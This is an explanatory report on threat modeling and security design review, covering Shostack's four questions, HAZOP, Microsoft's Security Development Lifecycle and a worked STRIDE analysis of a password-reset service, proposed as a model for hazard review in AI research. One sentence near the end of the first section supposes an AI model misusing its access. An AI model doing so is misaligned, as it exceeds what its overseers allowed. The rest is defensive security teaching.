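# Security design review and threat modeling as a model for lightweight hazard review in AI research

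## What are security design review and threat modeling, and what do they share with hazard review?

Software companies use security design review and threat modeling to find security problems in a system before building it. Threat modeling means describing a system, asking what could go wrong with it, deciding what to do, and checking the result. In a security design review, people examine a planned system for security problems, usually with someone outside the project team. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, trace the systematic form of threat modeling to Microsoft, about twenty years earlier. Hazard review is broader and means examining planned work, before it starts, for ways it could cause harm by accident or by intent. Chemical engineers have had a formal method of this kind since the 1960s, aimed mostly at accidents.

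Threat modeling and design review are separate steps in principle, but they overlap in practice. In *PW.2*, part of its guidance on secure software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that a qualified person who took no part in the design, or an automated check, confirm that the design meets its security requirements and addresses the risks the team has identified. Threat modeling is how the team identifies those risks. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organizations and found no agreed definition of threat modeling. Several described colleagues doing something very similar without calling it that. Someone from the security team usually facilitated the session, so a person from outside the design team was already involved at the threat modeling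 stage.

### The vocabulary, on a cash machine

Suppose a bank is planning a new cash machine. A customer inserts a card, types a PIN and asks for money. The machine passes the request to the bank's central computer, which approves or refuses it.

A threat is something that could go wrong in a system because a person or program misuses it. At a cash machine, for example, someone with a stolen card might empty the account. The bank can't eliminate this threat while the machine still pays out cash. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Basic Concepts and Terminology* (2025), a textbook chapter, also treats threats as inherent, because any system that holds a secret faces the threat of someone revealing it.

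A vulnerability is a weakness in the system that makes a threat possible, and it is the part the bank can change. If the machine accepts any number of PIN guesses, a thief can try all 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. A mitigation is a measure that removes a vulnerability, makes it harder to exploit, or limits the damage. If the machine keeps the card after three wrong PINs, a thief guessing at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. A daily withdrawal limit doesn't change those odds, but it caps how much the thief can take. The usual formula for risk is impact multiplied by likelihood. Keeping the card lowers the likelihood, and the withdrawal limit lowers the impact. The Wisconsin chapter warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously, because a very rare catastrophe and a common nuisance can get the same score.

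A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A cash machine has one at the keypad and card slot, where anyone can put in anything. It has another between the machine and the central computer, because a thief might open the machine or attach a device to its cable. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) argue in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* that designs are inherently weak when they place security checks in equipment an attacker can reach. By that reasoning, the central computer should check the customer's balance, even if checking it in the machine would be more convenient.

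Last, a gate is a point in a project that the team cannot pass until someone has done a stated check or granted an exception. The bank might forbid installing any new model until a reviewer has checked the design. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, its set of required security activities for each phase of building software, has such a gate just before release. An exception is a recorded decision by a named person to go ahead even though the system does not meet a requirement. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a NIST draft (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), recommends recording the reason for each exception and reviewing it periodically.

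### Flaws in the design and mistakes in the code

Suppose the design for the cash machine has the three-guess limit, but a programmer makes a bug by writing the comparison wrongly, and the machine allows a fourth guess. If instead nobody thought about repeated guessing, the machine has a design flaw. The programmer can build exactly what the design describes, and a thief can still guess as many times as he likes. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a well-known list of the main security risks in web applications, makes the same distinction in *Insecure Design*. Even perfect programming can't fix an insecure design, because nobody created the control that the system needed.

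Reviewers can find design flaws, but not bugs, before any code exists. A bug is a difference between what the design calls for and what the program does, so there can't be one until there is a program. A design exists as soon as the team can sketch it on a whiteboard, and people can question the sketch. Arce and colleagues describe a user who logs in at a public terminal and walks away, so that the next person continues under the first user's name. A reviewer could catch that from a drawing by asking what happens if the user leaves. NIST (2021) recommends eleven techniques for verifying software, including threat modeling specifically to find design-level security problems. The other techniques are still needed, because programmers can introduce any number of bugs when they implement a sound design.

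At a workshop in early 2014, Arce and colleagues, a group of practitioners and academics, pooled flaws from their own organizations' design reviews and from outside data. They concluded that many systems are breached because of design flaws, and that the field had paid more attention to bugs than to design flaws. This is the judgment of people who do design reviews professionally, and they give no count. OWASP's Top Ten is consistent with their conclusion. Insecure design ranked fourth in the 2021 edition, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* lists it sixth in the current one.

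The other argument for looking early is that problems take less effort to fix. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) compares software to poured concrete because once other programs rely on a file format or an interface, changing it means changing them too. Teams that find a problem late also have fewer options and tend to argue about whether it matters. Booth and colleagues state the general principle that earlier security work takes less effort to reach the same level of security.

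### The four questions

Adam Shostack worked on threat modeling at Microsoft and now runs a consultancy that teaches it. Between 2006 and 2014 he settled on four questions, and most current methods follow some version of them. He is particular about the wording, and his reasons explain much of how the practice works.

*What are we working on?* The team describes the system, often with a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, processes and data stores and the data that moves between them. In an earlier wording, found in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the introduction to Shostack's 2014 book, the question was what "you" are building. Shostack changed "you" to "we" because "you" sounded like a consultant interrogating a client, and changed "building" to "working on" to keep the analysis on the part that is changing now. If the bank's team is adding withdrawals by phone, it describes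 the phone and the new messages but not the card slot.

A team that reviews just its own part of a system may miss threats that arise only from how the parts fit together. Shostack concedes that this worries some practitioners, but argues that as the scope widens, the people in the room can act on a smaller share of the findings. A narrow scope therefore seems reasonable for a quick review, though the missed threats could well be the serious ones.

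To answer *What can go wrong?*, the team lists threats, sometimes with the help of prompts. The best-known set of prompts is STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat from Microsoft. Shostack left the word "threat" out of the question so that people without security training could answer it and nobody would spend the meeting on definitions.

*What are we going to do about it?* The team can mitigate a risk, drop the feature that causes it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Shostack describes a team that decides not to collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up, because guarding them would be a burden and nobody would use them again. Repairs go on the team's ordinary work list. Shostack doesn't count them as part of threat modeling, just as testers don't count fixing bugs as testing. This is a fair convention, but it makes threat modeling look cheaper, and cost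 figures that include repairs can't be compared with figures that leave them out.

The question *Did we do a good job?* began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found any threats, and recorded and fixed them. Shostack later added softer questions, such as whether participants would do it again or recommend it to colleagues. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners, asks only whether the job was "good enough". Neither version solves the basic problem that a team can't see the threats it missed. Yskout and colleagues say the field still lacks validated measures of quality.

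### The comparison with engineering hazard analysis

None of the four questions is specific to computers, and engineers had a similar method decades earlier. The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI had found that the quality of its plant reviews depended too heavily on who was on the study team, and it wanted a procedure that would reduce that dependence. The method spread through the chemical industry after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

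A HAZOP team goes through a full description of a process part by part, using a fixed list of guidewords that each suggest a way the process might depart from its design. For every credible departure, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations. The ASEMS guide gives the example of a tanker pumping fuel to a ship at 500 litres a minute. One cause of "no flow" is a closed valve at the pump's inlet, which makes the pump run dry. Fuel may then leak into the sea and catch fire if anything ignites it. The existing safeguards are the operator's training and a stop button, and the team recommends an automatic cut-out. Under "reverse flow", the team finds that fuel can siphon back when someone disconnects the hose, and recommends a non-return valve.

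Like a hazard review, a threat model has a description of the system, a list of prompts, a group of people who know the system, and a record of what could go wrong and what to do about it. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, note that analysts have extended HAZOP to software.

Hazard review and security analysis differ in what they assume about people. The safeguards on the refuelling sheet, such as the operator's training, make sense only if everyone aboard wants the transfer to go well, while security analysis assumes that somebody doesn't. Intent hardly matters for listing consequences, since the pump runs dry whoever closed the valve, but it matters a great deal for estimating likelihood. *Failure modes and effects analysis*, another standard engineering method, includes a score for how often each failure occurs. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) points out that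 this score reflects the likelihood of faults and is of little use for attacks.

If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand uses, and fail independently, both fail together once in a million. But an attacker who knows how to defeat both will defeat them at the same time. HAZOP concentrates on single failures, as the ASEMS guide acknowledges, whereas an attacker typically chooses a sequence of steps that work together. The likelihood of an attack can also rise suddenly. The Wisconsin chapter describes a critical 2018 vulnerability in Drupal, a popular system for running websites. Anyone could scan a site to see which version it ran. Once the fix was public, attackers learned the details of the vulnerability from it and automated attacks on every site that had not installed it. Records of past failures would not have predicted this rise in attacks.

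Hazard analysis and threat modeling can each find problems that the other misses. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies both to one ship system. STPA-Sec, a hazard-analysis method adapted to security, starts from the losses to avoid and the control structure, meaning which parts command which. It had no threat model to suggest new causes, so finding out how someone might take over the engine controller required separate threat modeling of the components. STRIDE gave a systematic list of threats to each component. This is one team's comparison on one system, but the result is consistent with how the methods work. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) notes that STRIDE, in turn, has no category for physical harm. An analyst who applied it to a medical device could work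 through all six prompts without considering injury to a patient. A co-author of the textbook helped devise STRIDE, which gives the criticism some weight. A hazard review that covers both accidents and deliberate harm would need prompts from both kinds of analysis.

### What "lightweight" means

The project's own team does a lightweight review in minutes to hours, leaving outside experts to focus on the riskiest cases. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide* counts even just asking the four questions as threat modeling.

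This division of labor is close to what Verreydt and colleagues found in the Netherlands. Development teams were generally responsible for starting threat modeling, together with the product owner and an architect. Organizations that made it compulsory did so for particular applications, such as those with sensitive data or a large effect on the business. The interviewees feared that a general requirement would turn it into box-ticking. The government agency that sponsored the study supplied the first contacts, and all the interviewees had security jobs, so the evidence on what developers think is second-hand.

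Full-scale threat modeling takes more time than a lightweight review. Yskout and colleagues studied 20 projects that the Belgian firm Toreon carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019, each involving around ten people. The firm's experts spent an average of about 69 hours on each project. In one project that the researchers examined in detail, the experts spent 45 hours, 21 in meetings and 24 on analysis, preparation and checking outside them. A lightweight review keeps a short version of the meetings and drops most of the other work. The meetings may be the right part to keep, because they give people a shared understanding of the system. But the experts did the solitary work because people overlook things in lively meetings, and a team that skips it will probably miss more. Yskout and colleagues nonetheless want a version that scales down to a small team with one enthusiastic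 "security champion", a team member who handles routine security questions and need not be an expert.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* records that NIST has already extended its secure-development guidance to building AI models. An AI laboratory might also want the lightweight form for its research, since it starts many experiments, presumably few of them dangerous, and cannot give each one a week of expert time. The harm it worries about could come from an accident, a person with bad intentions, or a model that misuses its access.

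## How did Microsoft make security review a condition of shipping?

In early 2000, Microsoft set up a group of two or three people, called the Secure Windows Initiative, to read all the code in Windows, find the security bugs and report them for others to fix. Steve Lipner, who ran the company's security response center at the time, calls that plan "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The group turned to training developers and advising one product team at a time. Michael Howard, a member of the group, says in recollections Microsoft published in 2022 that this worked well but didn't scale. Teams kept asking him the same questions about code, so he and a colleague wrote a book to answer them.

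### From a memo to a mandatory process

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, attacked Microsoft's web server software, and some customers reconsidered using it. Late that year the team behind .NET, a platform for building and running programs, stopped all other work to look for security bugs. This halt involved between 1,000 and 2,000 people and served as a trial run for a much larger one.

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates emailed all full-time employees about Trustworthy Computing. When teams had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register, a technology news site, reprinted the memo with a sceptical introduction. Gates had praised a change that stopped viruses from spreading through the Outlook email program, and the site replied that Microsoft made it only after years of public humiliation.

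The Windows division was already planning its halt, known as the "security push", when the memo went out. Lipner described it to Stevenson that September in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four people trained the 8,500 people who contributed to Windows. From February 1 until the end of March, they all worked only on security. They began with threat models, which they used to decide which code to review first, based on how exposed each part was and how badly it could fail. Sample code got the highest priority even though it doesn't run as part of Windows, because outside developers copy it into their own programs. Each file needed sign-off from an individual developer. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products then held similar halts of one to two months each.

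The halts came late in development and disrupted schedules. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, say that during the pushes teams did in a few weeks what they should have spread across the whole project. Lipner and Howard also doubt that the pushes would have gone nearly as well without active support from top management. Microsoft created the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) to spread the work out.

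Lipner and his colleagues took the plan to Microsoft's senior leaders, who approved it, and the company launched the SDL in July 2004. Howard called it "absolutely mandatory" in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, and said the order came from Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that product groups worked in very different ways, so his team tried to require only the steps it knew would help. The team's evidence at the time was mostly a drop in reported vulnerabilities after the first security pushes, and in 2005 Lipner and Howard still thought it was too early for firm conclusions.

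### Which products the rule covered

The SDL applied to any software that Microsoft expected to handle personal or sensitive information, to run in a business or other organization, or to connect to a network. Lipner and Howard give stand-alone games for very young children, such as the "Magic School Bus" series, as an example of exempt software. Even exempt games were not allowed to interfere with the security of the operating system they ran on.

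Anyone who knows what a product is for can apply these criteria in a minute, without estimating any risk. But the criteria cover nearly every product. In a simplified guide for other companies, Microsoft (2010) suggests that it may be easier to list the projects that don't need such controls.

### The security advisor

During planning, a product team asked the central security team for a security advisor, whom Microsoft's staff called the "security buddy". The advisor reviewed the team's plans and told it which security milestones it had to meet, based on the project's size, complexity and risk. The advisor stayed with the team until release and told its managers whether the security work was on track, to avoid surprises near the deadline.

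Microsoft's 2010 guide describes the advisor as both an expert and an auditor, and says the project team must not interfere with the auditor's verdict. The two roles are a little awkward to combine, because an advisor who helped plan a team's security work, though independent of the team, is partly auditing their own advice. Combining them saves time, however, since an advisor who has followed a project for a year already knows it.

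### From threat models to tests

Product teams did their own threat modeling, one component at a time. Suppose a component displays pictures that arrive by email. The team first lists what the component has to protect, such as the user's files, and how someone could reach the component, such as by sending a picture. It then identifies threats and estimates how likely each one is to cause harm. A stranger might, for example, send a malformed picture that makes the program run hidden commands. Finally, the team chooses a countermeasure, such as checking that the picture fits in the memory set aside for it.

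The threat model then guides the rest of the work. Programmers take special care over the size check, because the user's safety depends on it, and testers try to get past it. One way is fuzzing, or feeding a program deliberately damaged data. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* suggests taking valid files, swapping random bytes or making a number far too large, and watching what the program does. Testers have to set up the fuzzing tool separately for each file format and network protocol, and the threat model helps them choose which to try first.

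Other checks applied to all code, regardless of the threat model. Developers ran tools that scan source code for common errors, and reviewers read code by hand because the tools missed some. Microsoft also banned certain old text-copying functions in new code and required teams to turn on a compiler option that detects some memory errors while a program runs. The compiler option is a secure default, a tool or setting that prevents a kind of mistake so reviewers don't have to look for it.

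Once the software had all its features, the team held its own security push, updating its threat models and reviewing code again. Lipner and Howard admit that the timing was a historical accident, since Windows was at that stage in early 2002. They kept it because reviewers could then examine the finished code, including old code left unchanged in the current version. In its 2010 guide, Microsoft gives another reason to revisit the threat model at this point: finished programs often differ a good deal from their designs.

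Lipner and Howard report that members of the central team agreed threat modeling was the most important part of the SDL, though they present this as opinion. They argue that bug counts understate its value because they leave out the bugs a good threat model prevents. The argument is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. They also say that a threat model is useless if the team doesn't act on it.

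### The Final Security Review

Before release, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review to decide whether the software was secure enough to ship to customers. Lipner and Howard say the review took place two to six months before completion, depending on the software's scope. The code had to be stable by then so that the team was reviewing what customers would receive.

The product team first filled in a questionnaire. Howard's sample questions include whether a component accepts connections from users who haven't identified themselves, which protocols the team has fuzzed, and whether and why any code runs with the operating system's own privileges. The answers showed the reviewers where to concentrate. A member of the security team then interviewed the product team.

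Every review included a second look at bugs that the product team had labelled as security problems and later decided were harmless. Some of those decisions could be honest mistakes, but a team near its deadline also has a motive to decide that a bug doesn't matter. The check takes little work, because someone has already found the bug and the reviewer only has to examine the team's reasoning. Howard's version also covers bugs marked "won't fix".

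Reviewers also asked whether the product shared vulnerabilities recently reported in similar software, including competitors' products. For a major version, they added penetration testing, in which skilled testers attack the product as a hacker would.

Lipner and Howard write that the review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". Reviewers couldn't expect to find every remaining vulnerability, so a pass didn't mean the product had none. Their job was to give the product team and top management an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack. If they found a pattern of vulnerabilities, the team was supposed to go back to the earlier phase and deal with the cause, perhaps by improving its training or tools. The same applied if penetration testers found many bugs, because fixing only those would probably leave similar ones that the testers had missed.

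Going back to fix problems takes time, which is a good reason to hold the review months before release. Microsoft's later guidance, *Phase 5* (2012), schedules the review only four to six weeks before release and says it can last from a few days to six weeks, which leaves much less time for rework. It partly makes up for this by requiring the team to finish its earlier security milestones before the review starts.

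### The bug bar

Reviewers and product teams also needed to agree on which bugs were serious enough to delay a release. Microsoft at first used a scoring system called DREAD. Whoever reported a bug scored it from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of affected users and ease of discovery, then averaged the five scores.

Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, shows the problem with an invented example. Doug, a developer, finds that an attacker could read and change a product's database through a page meant for administrators. He thinks the attack needs expert knowledge and affects few users, and his scores of 5, 10, 2, 1 and 1 average 3.8. Tina, a tester, knows that free tools automate the attack and that the few affected users are administrators. She gives it 10 on every count. They describe the damage in identical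 words but score it differently. If Doug files the report, the company may well ship the product with the vulnerability.

Microsoft replaced the scores with a "bug bar", a table that assigns a severity to each kind of security bug. The person filing a bug chooses its effect from the six STRIDE categories, states whether it affects a server or a user's computer, and picks a description of its scope, such as whether an attacker has to log in first. The table then gives the severity. In Sullivan's setup for bug-tracking software, a team can raise the rating but not lower it. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* has four levels, illustrated here with bugs on a server.

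| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical | Someone who hasn't logged in can run their own code on the server from a distance |
| Important | Someone who hasn't logged in can crash the server with a single malicious packet |
| Moderate | A logged-in user can crash an email server by sending a particular message |
| Low | The server leaks random fragments of its memory |

In this sample table, an attacker's changes to Doug and Tina's database would count as tampering. The bug would be Important if the affected feature is on by default or reaches more than 10 percent of users, and Moderate if the feature is more specialized. Doug and Tina could still disagree about which rating applies, but Sullivan reports that Microsoft's own teams had to fix every security bug rated above Low before release, so under that rule either rating would lead to a fix.

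Microsoft's documents set different thresholds for release. The 2010 guide gives the example of a product with no known Critical or Important vulnerabilities, while the 2012 guidance rules out known vulnerabilities at all four severity levels. Both call for a fixed standard. Under the 2010 guide, the team sets the bar at the start of the project and never relaxes it. At that point nobody knows which bug will threaten the deadline, so nobody has a reason to argue for lowering the bar to let it through. Sullivan points out that an attacker will exploit a vulnerability even if the team found it a week before the deadline.

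### Exceptions and the power to stop a release

A team that couldn't meet an SDL requirement had to ask its security advisor for an exception, normally well before the final review. The 2010 guide gives old code and old designs as typical reasons, since a team may not be able to rebuild them in time. The advisor could grant an exception if the overall risk was tolerable. The team then recorded the problem and was supposed to fix it in the next release.

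Microsoft's current procedure for exceptions is stricter about documentation. According to Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, a team has to document why it needs the exception, how it can reduce the risk in the short term, how it will eventually comply, and when the exception expires. The severity of the risk determines which level of management reviews the exception. Someone has to revisit the decision when the exception expires, so it is less likely to become permanent by neglect.

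Under the 2012 guidance, if the advisor and the team couldn't agree, the advisor could not approve the product and the team could not release it. The team had to meet the requirement or take the dispute to higher management. For an escalation, the advisor and the team wrote a joint report on the risk and the reasons for the dispute, usually for the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that falsely claimed to be exempt, or shipped without approval, failed the review immediately, and both the team's executives and the security executive were told.

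An advisor could hold up a release, but executives made the final decision. They could presumably ship over the advisor's objection, so the "never relaxed" bug bar was somewhat less absolute than it sounds. The burden was still on the product team, because the product didn't ship if nobody made a decision, and a manager who wanted to release it despite the objection had to get a senior executive to accept a documented risk.

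Microsoft's blog post *SDL Trickle Down Theory* discusses a press article about Scott Charney, a security executive who ordered teams not to ship at least a few times. The disputes went to Craig Mundie, the chief research and strategy officer, who upheld Charney each time. The blogger objects to the article's portrait of Charney as an "AxeMan", because many people at Microsoft could delay or even cancel a project, but concedes that without Mundie's backing the product managers might well have pushed ahead. The example is useful because Microsoft warns that its published guidance does not describe exactly what its teams do.

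### A small central team

The central security team wrote the rules, trained engineers, supplied the advisors and did the final reviews. Product teams built the threat models, ran the tools, tested the code and fixed what they found. Lipner and Howard say Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small compared with its engineering workforce. Advisors helped product teams solve their own problems, which kept responsibility with the people writing the software.

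This division of labor required every product team to know something about security. Engineers on covered products had to take training every year, which Lipner and Howard call a significant investment for a company of Microsoft's size. Under the 2010 guide, each team also has a security champion, who tracks security issues and reports to the advisor but isn't solely responsible for resolving them. Lipner and Howard prefer an in-house central team to consultants because product teams need to reach it often and trust it with sensitive information.

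The central team also investigated vulnerabilities that outsiders reported after release. Howard lists the questions its staff asked about each one, including which test or tool could have found it and whether Microsoft needed to change its training or process. As of 2005, the company used the answers to revise the SDL every January and July, so a mistake in one product could lead to a new check for every product.

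## How does a STRIDE threat model work, step by step?

STRIDE began as an internal Microsoft article, almost three years before the Gates memo. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) sorted threats into six categories and relayed a company task force's recommendation that every product team check its designs against them. Outsiders couldn't read the article for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Friends' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

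Kohnfelder and Garg gave definitions and examples but no procedure for going through a system. They also counted more things as threats than most later users of STRIDE do, including accidents, such as a user deleting sensitive files by mistake when the system keeps no record of who did it. They listed problems that software alone can't solve, such as a rogue administrator who already has every privilege, but still wanted each team to state whether its product dealt with them.

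### The six categories

Each category is the failure of a property a secure system should have. The pairs in this table come from *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), and the examples are for a cash machine.

| Threat | Meaning | Property that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A thief uses a stolen card and PIN |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Someone with access to the cable changes "refused" to "approved" |
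| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | A customer withdraws $200 and tells the bank it was somebody else |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone who shouldn't see it | Confidentiality | A hidden camera films customers typing their PINs |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unusable | Availability | Someone glues the card slot shut |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities without permission | Authorization | A customer gets into the technician's menu and orders a payout |

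Repudiation differs from the other threats because the dishonest customer used the machine exactly as the bank intended. The denial is a separate act, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison textbook points out. The bank's weakness is a lack of evidence, so the usual remedy is a better record of who did what.

The categories also overlap. Someone who gets into the technician's menu can then change the machine's records, which is tampering. Larry Osterman, a Windows engineer, concedes in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* that STRIDE is not a rigorous classification. In *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) describe an attacker who deletes a salesperson from a company's list so that she can't register her sales. They call this tampering, admit that it could equally be denial of service, and advise readers not to worry about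 the distinction. That seems right for a checklist, since a team that puts a threat in the wrong category has still found it.

### Drawing the system

Microsoft's early threat modeling methods were hard for people who weren't security experts. Shostack (2007) recalls in *The trouble with threat modeling* that some had as many as 11 steps. One step was to list the "assets" a component owns. An expert might manage this for a library that draws graphics on a screen, but anyone else would get stuck. Teams were also told to "think like an attacker". In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see how little such advice helps.

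By then Microsoft had cut the method to four steps: draw a diagram, list the threats, choose responses and check the result.

Suppose a company is planning a service for people who have forgotten their passwords. The user types an email address into a web page. The web server creates a token, a secret code that stands in for the forgotten password, and saves a copy. The mail service then sends the user a link containing the token. When the user follows the link and chooses a new password, the web server compares the token with its saved copy. Written as a list, the data flow diagram has these parts:

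- Outside party: the user
- Processes: the web server and the mail service
- Data store: the token store
- Flow 1: the user sends an email address to the web server
- Flow 2: the web server saves a token in the token store
- Flow 3: the web server passes the link to the mail service
- Flow 4: the mail service emails the link to the user
- Flow 5: the user sends the token and a new password to the web server
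- Flow 6: the token store returns the saved token to the web server

One trust boundary separates the user from everything else, and flows 1, 4 and 5 cross it. On a whiteboard, the user would be a box, each process a circle, the store a pair of parallel lines, each flow an arrow and the boundary a dotted line. The diagram has ten elements, not counting the boundary. Shostack says diagrams at Microsoft typically have 10 to 150.

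Hernan and colleagues offer some quick tests for a bad diagram. Data shouldn't appear from nowhere or disappear, so every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Data also can't move from a person to a disk without a process to carry it. The reset diagram fails the first test because the new password reaches the web server and goes no further. It should end up in the company's account database, which isn't in the diagram. The team could add the database or leave it to the group that runs it. Hernan and colleagues would probably want it added, since in their own example they insist on drawing the people who read a sales database, even though a designer might call them "out of scope".

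If the team leaves the database out, it should record that as an assumption. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, place the listing of assumptions at this stage because the assumptions later determine which threats apply. The reset team might also assume that browsers reach the web server over an encrypted connection, and that only the user can read the user's mailbox. Anyone who can read the mailbox can take over the account, however carefully the company builds the rest of the service. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer ask whether it is true.

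### Matching parts to categories

The next step is to decide which threats to look for in each part of the diagram. In Microsoft's standard method, known as "STRIDE per element", the part's type determines this.

| Part | Categories to check | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 |
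| Process | All six | 6 |

Each pairing of a part with a category is a cell for the team to examine. A diagram with E outside parties, F flows, S stores and P processes has 2E + 3F + 3S + 6P cells. The reset service has 2 + 18 + 3 + 12 = 35 cells, and its six flows account for more than half of them.

Data stores that hold logs get a fourth category, repudiation, because an attacker who deletes the log destroys the evidence.

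Shostack traces the mapping to an unpublished analysis by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of cases handled by Microsoft's security response center. The mapping concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, so he doesn't claim that it suits everyone. For example, it has no cell for information disclosure by an outside party, though he thinks that describes some privacy problems well. Engineers can use LINDDUN, which Wuyts and Joosen (2015) explain for those with little privacy expertise, to check the same kind of diagram for seven kinds of privacy threat. The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* lists non-repudiation as one of the seven, so evidence that STRIDE treats as a protection can threaten someone's privacy.

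The mapping also helps beginners know when to stop. Shostack recalls that when Microsoft just asked teams to brainstorm, they couldn't tell whether they had done enough. A team with 35 cells knows when it has looked at all of them. The drawback is how much there is to review. Osterman counts at least 18 threats for one "relatively tiny diagram" in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*. A 150-element diagram with the same mix of parts as the reset service would have 525 cells.

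Examining every cell doesn't prove that a system is secure. One cell may contain several threats, and the team may think of only one. Hernan and colleagues add that individually safe parts may not be safe together, because joining two systems often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

### Finding threats and choosing responses

For each cell, the team asks how the threat could happen. "Tampering with flow 5" is too vague to act on, so Microsoft's method supplies threat trees. Each tree starts with a general threat to one type of part and branches into more specific ways to carry it out. Scandariato and colleagues count 12 trees in the standard reference book. Threat trees are a ready-made form of the attack tree, an older technique that splits an attacker's goal into alternative routes and the steps each one requires. Teams can also draw their own trees, but Osterman reports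 in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling, then and now* that most people don't have the training to do it well.

Hernan and colleagues give an example in which using a tree reveals a threat nobody had considered. Salespeople send their figures to a central server, and the analysis has already covered interception, forged data and a fake server. The first question in the tree for tampering with a flow is whether the system has a defense against replay, in which someone sends a valid message again. Eric, who is competing with a colleague for a trip to Hawaii, could submit the same sales twice. A check for forged data wouldn't catch him, because each message would be genuine.

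The same question applies to flow 5 of the reset service, where someone might reuse an old link. Here are six of the 35 cells, each with one threat and a response.

| Cell | Threat | Response |
|---|---|---|
| User: spoofing | A stranger requests a reset for someone else's account and guesses the token | Use a random 128-bit token instead of a six-digit code |
| User: repudiation | A user resets the password, spends money from the account and blames a hacker | Log the time and network address of every reset |
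| Flow 4: information disclosure | Someone intercepts the email and uses the link first | Make the link expire after 15 minutes and accept the remaining risk |
| Flow 5: tampering | Someone finds an old link in a shared computer's history and uses it again | Delete each token after its first use |
| Token store: information disclosure | An employee copies unused tokens and resets other people's passwords | Store only a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse |
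| Mail service: denial of service | Someone requests thousands of resets, and genuine emails get stuck in the queue | Limit the number of requests |

The first cell shows why details matter. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the server allows 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker can try 900,000 of them in the 15 minutes before the link expires, which gives a 90 percent chance of success. A 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the same attacker has practically no chance.

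A threat's category narrows the possible responses. For information disclosure, Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) recommends access controls or encryption. Shostack also ranks the responses. The best is to redesign the system so that the threat no longer applies, and the next best is to use a standard defense. A defense the team invents itself comes third and should be used with caution, because naive approaches to security rarely work. Accepting the risk comes last, and only as company policy allows. The reset team should therefore use a well-known hash function rather than invent its own way to scramble tokens.

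Responses can create new threats. If the limit on requests applies to each email address, someone can use up a victim's allowance and lock the victim out of the reset service. Logging resets adds a store, which has four cells because it is a log, and a flow from the web server, which has three, so the team now has 42 cells instead of 35. This is one reason to update the diagram after choosing responses and review the parts that changed.

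STRIDE has no set format for recording threats. Scandariato and colleagues had students describe each threat in a short misuse scenario, with a section on how to prevent or detect it. For everyday work, Shostack recommends filing threats as bugs and responses as features, because developers already know how to handle both.

In the last step, the team checks that it has covered every cell, that every threat has a response, and that the diagram matches the finished code. At Microsoft, individuals had to sign off that the model was accurate and included all the trust boundaries.

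### Merging similar cells

Many cells involve nearly the same question, so teams merge them. Tuma and colleagues list this "threat reduction" among the regular activities of a STRIDE analysis. Merging is easiest in the diagram, before the search for threats begins. Hernan and colleagues suggest that a team may be able to combine similar elements if they use the same technology and lie within the same trust boundary.

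In the reset service, flows 2 and 6 share one database connection between the web server and the token store. An intruder who can read or cut that connection affects both, so the team can treat them as one flow and remove three cells. Flows 1 and 5 both go from the browser to the web server over the same encrypted connection, and merging them removes another three. That leaves four flows and 2 + 12 + 3 + 12 = 29 cells.

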